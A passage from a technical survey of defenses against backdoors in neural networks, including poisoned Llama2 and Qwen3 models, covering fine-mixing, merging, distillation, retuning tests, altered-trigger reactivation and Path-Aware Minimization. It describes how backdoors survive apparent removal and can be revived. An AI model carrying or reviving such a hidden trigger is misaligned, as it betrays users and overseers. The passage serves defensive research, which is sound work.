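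| | Fixed sentence | 86.7 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| | Sentence structure | 87.2 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| | Rewriting style | 87.0 | 50.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, abuse | Rare word | 48.6 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| | Fixed sentence | 82.1 | 69.3 | 2.3 |
| | Sentence structure | 87.6 | 79.8 | 59.6 |
| | Rewriting style | 60.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Fine-mixing beat plain fine-tuning in every row, but it removed backdoors reliably only on Qwen3-8B, and even there the sentence-structure trigger still worked. In BERT, the success rate of a trigger of that kind had fallen from 97.5% to 22.1%. The two large models gave very different results despite being almost the same size, so model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

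Keeping half the weights may explain part of it, since that is well above the range of 0.05 to 0.3 that worked for BERT. A smaller ρ might have removed more. Refusals may also be harder to remove because chat models are already trained to refuse some requests. The backdoor also doesn't cause every refusal. A Llama2 model trained without poisoned data refused 33% of instructions in the trigger's sentence structure, so an ASR near zero wasn't a realistic goal for that row.

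Fine-mixing had little measurable effect on capability. In the abuse experiments, the judge considered an average of 54% of ordinary instructions well answered on Llama2, up from 51% before fine-mixing, and 86% on Qwen3, up from 82%. A version of Qwen3 trained without poison scored 90%. The clean weights may have restored abilities that the poisoned training had damaged. But the test used only 218 instructions and didn't cover safety. If the only clean checkpoint predates safety training, returning weights to it could also weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Kim and colleagues saw this side effect when they edited out a backdoor direction.

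Kim and Lee's own defense lowered the ASR for abuse to below 1% on every trigger. But it requires the defender to plant extra triggers during the original instruction tuning, so it cannot repair a model that someone else has already trained. The defended Qwen3 model also answered only 78% of ordinary instructions well.

### Merging with other models

Fine-mixing takes each weight from one model or the other. Merging averages them:

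w = (1 − λ)w_B + λw_other

Suppose a backdoor moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.8. Merging the model equally with the clean one sets the weight to 0.5. Fine-mixing with ρ = 0.5 leaves it at 0.8 or returns it to 0.2, with equal probability. Merging weakens every backdoor change by the same proportion, while Fine-mixing removes some changes completely.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging the suspect model with several others from public sources. If a weight is 0.8 in the suspect model and still at its original 0.2 in three others, the average is 0.35. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the backdoors are different, because averaging dilutes each one. However, *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes attacks in which the merged model inherits a backdoor from one of its sources.

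A defender can also train the second model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who has sent a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the result. The defender trains another model on less than 10% of the training data, merges it with the returned one and adds harmless explanations of keywords to each prompt. On five language models, including GPT-J and Llama-2, this lowered the ASR of advanced attacks by up to 98%. That figure combines the effects of the merge and the added text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of merging. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar merge but trains the second model with LoRA to reduce the compute needed.

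ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), is more selective. It collects vectors that describe how known backdoors change a model's weights, then suppresses the parts of the suspect model's weights that align with them. A company could build this collection once for each architecture and reuse it on many models, which would reduce the work per model. How well the method handles a new backdoor presumably depends on how closely that backdoor resembles the ones in the collection.

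### Adding noise and then distilling

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes UNDO, a method more similar to the random reset. It comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a known capability from a model. The developer first trains the model to suppress the unwanted capability, then copies the model and partly corrupts all the copy's weights with noise. The developer then trains the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. In the paper's experiments, the capability was harder to restore after UNDO than after several competing methods.

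This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the developer in an unlearning experiment knows what to remove and can suppress it in the teacher before distillation. A defender facing an unknown trigger would have to distill from a teacher that still has the backdoor, as Pang and colleagues did. Their image networks usually lost the backdoor, but some relearned it when the tuning images resembled triggered ones. Text for distilling a language model would have to cover far more topics and styles, so some of it would be more likely to resemble triggered text and cause the model to relearn the backdoor.

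### Data, computation and accuracy

In their language-model experiments, Kim and Lee trained on at most about 520,000 tokens, counting repeated passes. Bouger and colleagues used about 84 million tokens in each removal run, or roughly 650 for every entry in Llama's vocabulary.

By a standard estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern data-center GPU running at a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need just under three hours for this, and about a minute for 520,000 tokens. In practice, the memory requirements would mean splitting the work over several GPUs. These estimates cover the existing runs but not recovery from a random reset, since neither group reset any weights to random values. After such a reset, the rarest tokens would probably determine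 how much text the defender needs.

Distillation raises the computation per token by about a third because the teacher has to process the same text. Storing the teacher's outputs in advance is impractical because 84 million tokens, with 128,256 two-byte probabilities each, would fill about 21 terabytes. The defender would instead keep the teacher in memory during training, which takes another 16 GB. The larger burden is the amount of text a damaged model needs before it works well again. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* says that distillation takes considerably more computation than unlearning by fine-tuning, but that it adds little for a developer who already plans to distill the model into a more efficient one.

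Experiments on vision transformers suggest that a defense can lower accuracy even when it takes little computation. FST reduced the accuracy of Swin models on Tiny-ImageNet from 85.22% to 79.67%, and Min and colleagues found similar losses with other defenses that retrained the same models. Accuracy fell to 81.25% with sharpness-aware fine-tuning, 80.50% with I-BAU and 78.62% with Natural Gradient Fine-tuning. FST removed the backdoors, but the other three left average ASRs of 58%, 70% and 45%, respectively. All four methods retrained a large pretrained network on 5,000 images, about 25 per class, and a defender with so little data should expect to lose several points of accuracy with any of them.

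## Whether the backdoor is gone or only dormant

The ASR measures how often the original trigger works on the current model. It can fall to zero while the network still detects the trigger, if the link from there to the target label is broken. The earlier three-feature example shows how easily that link can return. Triggered images of the other class had features (0, 2, 3), and FST's penalty lowered the output weight on the trigger's feature from 1 to 0.5, which brought their score down to −0.5. If someone then trains the output layer on one of these images with the target label, a single gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (1, −1, 0.5) to about (1, −0.88, 0.69). The triggered image now scores 0.31, so the backdoor works again, and the network still classifies clean images correctly.

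In a network that never learned the trigger, the same image would have features (0, 2, 0) and a score of −2. The same training step would raise the score only to −1.65. To make the score positive, training would have to reverse a weight required to classify clean images of the other class. How quickly a backdoor returns is therefore evidence of how much of it survived the defense.

### The retuning test

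Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to several defenses, including their own FST, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained each cleaned model for five epochs on a small set of clean images mixed with a few triggered ones that carried the target label. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, of which five were triggered for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker had originally used 2,500 triggered images, so the test used at most 0.4% as many.

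The table shows ASR averaged over these four attacks, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The BTI-DBF defense reconstructs likely triggers and trains the network to resist them. "Exact purification" means fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels, which a defender could do only if they knew the trigger.

| Model | ASR before retuning (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
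|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |

FST had the lowest ASR of the five practical defenses before retuning and the second highest afterward, so ASR, the usual measure of success, did not predict how well the repair would last. The FST models still averaged 94.0% clean accuracy after retuning, so their owner could not have told from clean accuracy that the backdoor was back.

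Other settings gave similar results. Over six combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate, the FST models had an average ASR of about 85% after retuning, and the lowest for any single attack was 56%. ANP averaged about 82% over the four combinations in which Min and colleagues tested it. There were a few exceptions among the other defenses. For example, retuning raised the ASR of a Blended backdoor planted at 1% poisoning to only 0.82% after ANP had removed it, compared with a rise from zero to 99.90% after FST.

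### What the controls rule out

The never-poisoned control network rules out the possibility that a few triggered images can teach any network the backdoor within five epochs. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images very low because larger numbers, such as ten for BadNets, would have raised this network's ASR significantly. Even with one image, its ASR for Blended reached 8.12%.

Exact purification starts from the poisoned weights, as the other defenses do, and its ASR is low after retuning. This shows that a previously poisoned network doesn't always relearn the backdoor quickly. But exact purification also trains the network on triggered images with correct labels, and retuning has to overcome that training. The network may resist retuning partly because it learned to ignore the trigger, rather than because it lost every trace of the backdoor.

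Neither control shows whether the defense itself makes a network easier to poison. FST leaves the output layer with new, briefly trained weights, and such a layer might learn any new trigger quickly. Running FST on a network that was never poisoned and then retuning it in the same way would test this. If its ASR stayed low, that would confirm that the rapid return comes from the old backdoor. The old backdoor is still the most plausible explanation, because five quite different defenses gave similar results.

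### Who would retrain the model

One objection to the retuning test is that an attacker who can train the cleaned model can plant a new backdoor and doesn't need the old one. Planting a new one would probably not take much more effort, judging by the sample numbers chosen for the test. With BadNets, five triggered images revived the old backdoor, and ten would have been enough to significantly affect a network that had never had a backdoor.

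However, the person who retrains the model may not be the attacker. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, cite a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, which they typically fine-tuned for their own purposes. If such users collect new data from the source the attacker poisoned, a few triggered examples could accidentally revive the backdoor. One image in 1,000 was enough for Blended. The survey doesn't show how often this happens. The new examples would also need to pair the trigger with the target label, and someone who fine-tunes the model for a different task, with different labels, may never supply them.

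Retuning is therefore better evidence of what remains in a network than of how much danger its users face. Defenders can use it only in experiments where the trigger is known, but those experiments can still help them choose a defense.

### Altered triggers

An attacker may also be able to revive a backdoor without retraining, by using an altered version of the trigger. Min and colleagues found that altered triggers raised the attack success rate (ASR) of cleaned CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points. Alterations made for one defense had an average ASR of 32.1% on models cleaned with others. The altered triggers rarely worked on networks that had never been poisoned, partly because Min and colleagues looked for alterations specific to the backdoor.

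*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On models cleaned with FST, the original triggers had an average ASR of 2.40%. Altered triggers reached 96.49% when the attacker could inspect the model's weights and 55.27% when the attacker could only send it inputs and see its scores.

These rates overstate how much of the backdoor was left. On CIFAR-10 networks of the same design that had never been poisoned, altered triggers worked 85.00% of the time when the attacker had access to the weights and 56.98% when the attacker did not. An attacker without access therefore did no better against FST models than against networks that had never had a backdoor. Tiny-ImageNet gives stronger evidence that some of the backdoor remained. With access, altered triggers worked 71.04% of the time on cleaned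 models, averaged over attacks and defenses, compared with 39.76% on never-poisoned ones. Without access, the rates were 40.81% and 14.02%.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what remained inside the cleaned networks. For each layer, they picked out the neurons that the trigger affected most in the poisoned model. They then compared these neurons' activity on triggered images between models, using a similarity score S that equals 1 for identical activity. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

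(S_cleaned − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_cleaned compares the cleaned model with the poisoned one, and S_clean compares a never-poisoned model with the poisoned one. If these are 0.7 and 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means the neurons respond as they did in the poisoned model, and 0 means they respond as they would in a clean one.

FST had a high coefficient despite its low ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it mainly breaks the backdoor's connection to the target label by resetting the output layer. This is evidence against the original account of FST, in which the penalty works by moving the features, and it fits the example at the start of this section. But a low coefficient doesn't guarantee lasting removal. I-BAU had a relatively low coefficient, and its models still regained almost all of their ASR in the retuning test. However,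 these two results come from different research groups, which used different poisoned models.

### The path back to the poisoned model

To explain why exact purification lasts and the other defenses don't, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity. Two networks with weights W₀ and W₁ are linearly mode connected if the loss does not rise along the straight line between them:

W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t from 0 to 1

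If the loss does rise in between, the rise is called a barrier. Wei and colleagues used a similar line to motivate D3.

Min and colleagues set W₀ to the poisoned model and W₁ to a cleaned one. Along the line between them, they plotted the backdoor error (the share of triggered test images on which the attack fails) instead of the loss. They interpreted the rise in this error as a barrier between two separate regions of low loss. But the error must rise somewhere, because it is near 0% at the poisoned end and near 100% at the cleaned end, so where it rises is more informative than the rise itself.

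With exact purification, the backdoor stayed disabled until t fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight comes from the poisoned model. With the other defenses, the ASR rose above 20% at points below t = 0.5 where exact purification still kept it at or below 2%. Error on clean images barely changed along the lines. Min and colleagues concluded that ordinary defenses stop as soon as the ASR is low, when the model is still close to networks with a working backdoor, so a little retraining can restore the backdoor.

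This is different from the cleaned weights being too close to the poisoned ones. In the three-feature example, the poisoned output weights are (1, −1, 1). The table compares three possible repairs, which all classify clean images correctly. The last column shows how many gradient steps of size 0.1, on one triggered image, bring the backdoor back.

| Repaired weights | Distance from poisoned weights | Backdoor works when t is below | Steps to revive it |
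|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (7, −1, 0.5) | 6.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (1, −1, −2) | 3.0 | 0.11 | 7 |

The second repair moves furthest from the poisoned model, but mostly by changing a weight that triggered images don't use, so it is as easy to undo as the first. The third moves half as far but is much harder to undo. In practice it would be harder still, because seven such steps would also make the network misclassify clean images, and the clean examples in a retuning set would counteract that.

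The position of the rise is still only an indirect measure, because retraining doesn't have to follow a straight line and t records a fraction of the distance rather than the distance itself. The comparison also includes only one durable method, exact purification, and unlike the others it has the real trigger. A better test of the explanation is to make a defense move further along this path and see whether the repair lasts longer.

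### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to do this. It needs images that resemble triggered ones and gets them from BTI-DBF's trigger reconstruction. It trains on these images, with their correct labels, and on the clean tuning set. Starting from the poisoned weights W₀, PAM repeats four steps to update the current weights W.

1. Find the direction from the current model back to the poisoned one, (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
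2. Move a distance ρ in that direction to get a temporary model, W̃.
3. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at W̃.
4. Return to W and apply that gradient there: W ← W − η∇L(W̃), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the model has two weights, with W₀ = (0, 0) and W = (3, 4), and ρ is 0.5. The direction back is (−0.6, −0.8), so W̃ = (2.7, 3.6). If the gradient there is (−0.2, −0.1) and η is 1, PAM changes W to (3.2, 4.1). (In the very first step W equals W₀, so there is no direction back, and the algorithm as written doesn't cover this case.)

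Once the reconstructed triggers stop working at W, the loss on those images is low and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights little. PAM uses the gradient at W̃, a distance ρ from W toward the poisoned model, where the triggers may still work. If they do, the gradient is larger and training continues. PAM settles only when the triggers fail at W̃ too. Unlike D3, it doesn't reward distance itself, so moving weights that the backdoor doesn't use doesn't improve its objective.

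The table gives average ASR and the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The poisoning rate is 5% except in the second row.

| Setting | FST, after retuning | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after retuning | Never poisoned, after retuning | Accuracy change, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 | −1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% | 91.9 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | +0.2 |
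| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 81.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 84.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −3.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 1.4 | −4.9 |

PAM models came close to never-poisoned ones except on Tiny-ImageNet, where retuning brought the ASR back to 14.26% for SSBA and 7.81% for BadNets. According to the paper's text, the ASR after retuning averages below 4.5% on all three datasets and accuracy drops by around two points, but its Tiny-ImageNet results are worse on both counts. The accuracy gain in the second row comes from the label-consistent attack, whose poisoned model was only 85.80% accurate. On the other three attacks in that row, PAM lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

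#### What the ablations show

BTI-DBF uses the same reconstructed triggers as PAM, yet its models regained an average ASR of 92.1%, so the triggers alone don't explain PAM's success. Min and colleagues also combined these triggers with sharpness-aware minimization, which, like PAM, takes its gradient at a nearby point, but not specifically one toward the poisoned model. The average ASR of these models rose from about 15% before retuning to 97% afterward. This is good evidence that the direction toward the poisoned model matters.

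They then varied ρ for a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used ρ = 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used couldn't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 92%. For this table, the rule would select 0.7, which works well. The rule also errs toward security, unlike choosing D3's λ by clean accuracy.

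The results fit the path-based explanation but don't fully separate it from other explanations. PAM trains on approximate triggers with correct labels, so, like exact purification, it may partly teach the network to resist the trigger. Min and colleagues retuned at only one learning rate on each dataset and did not test PAM against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Weight distance and lasting removal

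No one appears to have published a retuning test of D3. Wei and colleagues measured only whether the original triggers still worked. Their plots show that D3 moved the weights of the selected layer much further than plain fine-tuning did, and that triggered BadNets images returned to the clusters of their correct classes. Neither result would reveal a dormant backdoor. D3 pushes the same output layer as FST in much the same direction, so FST's poor results are a reason to doubt that D3's low ASR would last.

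Research on unlearning has tested the link between weight distance and lasting removal more directly, by checking whether further training brings back the examples or facts a model was made to forget. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made vision classifiers forget individual images. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell to around 50%, but fine-tuning on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100%. The distance between the original and unlearned weights and the linear mode connectivity between the two models both predicted resistance to relearning. Defenses built on these findings resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

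This supports the aims of both D3 and PAM, and it raises the possibility that clean fine-tuning alone could bring back a backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because forgotten photographs share many features with the remaining ones, while a trigger may have little in common with clean images. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training their repaired malware classifiers on clean data, the backdoor mostly did not return.

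Weight distance was a much poorer predictor of relearning in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) retrained 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters on a mixture of forgotten and retained text. The rank correlation between weight distance and how much forgotten text returned was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. Without the models made by their own method, the correlation was −0.10.

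Their alternative measure scores where the change falls. For a weight w whose input has activity a_f on the forgotten data and a_r on the retained data, they define

F = |w| a_f / a_r and R = |w| a_r / a_f

(omitting a small constant that prevents division by zero). A weight of 0.5 with activities of 6 and 2 has F = 1.5 and R ≈ 0.17, so it matters more to the forgotten data. The score is

cos(F, Δ²) − cos(R, Δ²)

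where Δ² lists the squared changes in all the weights and cos is the cosine similarity used in ULRL's penalty. It is high when unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter to the forgotten data. Its correlation with relearning was −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method.

Training on retained data cannot restore a weight whose input is zero on those data, for the same reason that clean fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons unchanged. Chen and colleagues note that this protection weakens when the new training data include forgotten examples, as they do in the retuning test. A backdoor defender would also need triggered inputs to compute the score, though reconstructed ones might work instead.

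Both sets of findings can be true. Siddiqui and colleagues studied image classifiers, where the methods they compared may have moved relevant weights along with the rest. Chen and colleagues compared methods whose distances ranged from about 1 to 190, because some made small changes to most weights and others deleted many weights. Distance may be a reasonable guide only when comparing similar methods.

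A large change in a model's features does not prove removal either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an experiment that made a 6-billion-parameter model forget a set of facts. The model's accuracy on those facts fell from 78.90% to zero, and a measure of how far its features had moved rose from 0 to 31.66. Relearning restored the accuracy to 78.21% and brought the feature measure back to 1.04.

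Other unlearning studies show how a relearning test can mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some models relearned little because their general abilities had collapsed. PAM's clean accuracy rules out such a collapse, but the choice of learning rate is a greater concern. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prevented relearning once the experimenters had tried enough learning rates. The training there used about a thousand questions on the forgotten subject, far more than the one to ten triggered images in the CIFAR-10 test, so it doesn't show that PAM would fail. But it does mean that testing one learning rate isn't enough to establish that a backdoor is gone.

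A retuning test of D3 would need to compare the cleaned network with one that never had the backdoor, since any network can learn the backdoor from enough triggered examples. *UNO* (2025) used this kind of control for image generators. On handwritten digits, all the unlearned models relearned less than models retrained without the forgotten data, but on photographs of faces they all relearned more. A test of D3 would therefore also need more than one dataset, as well as several learning rates.
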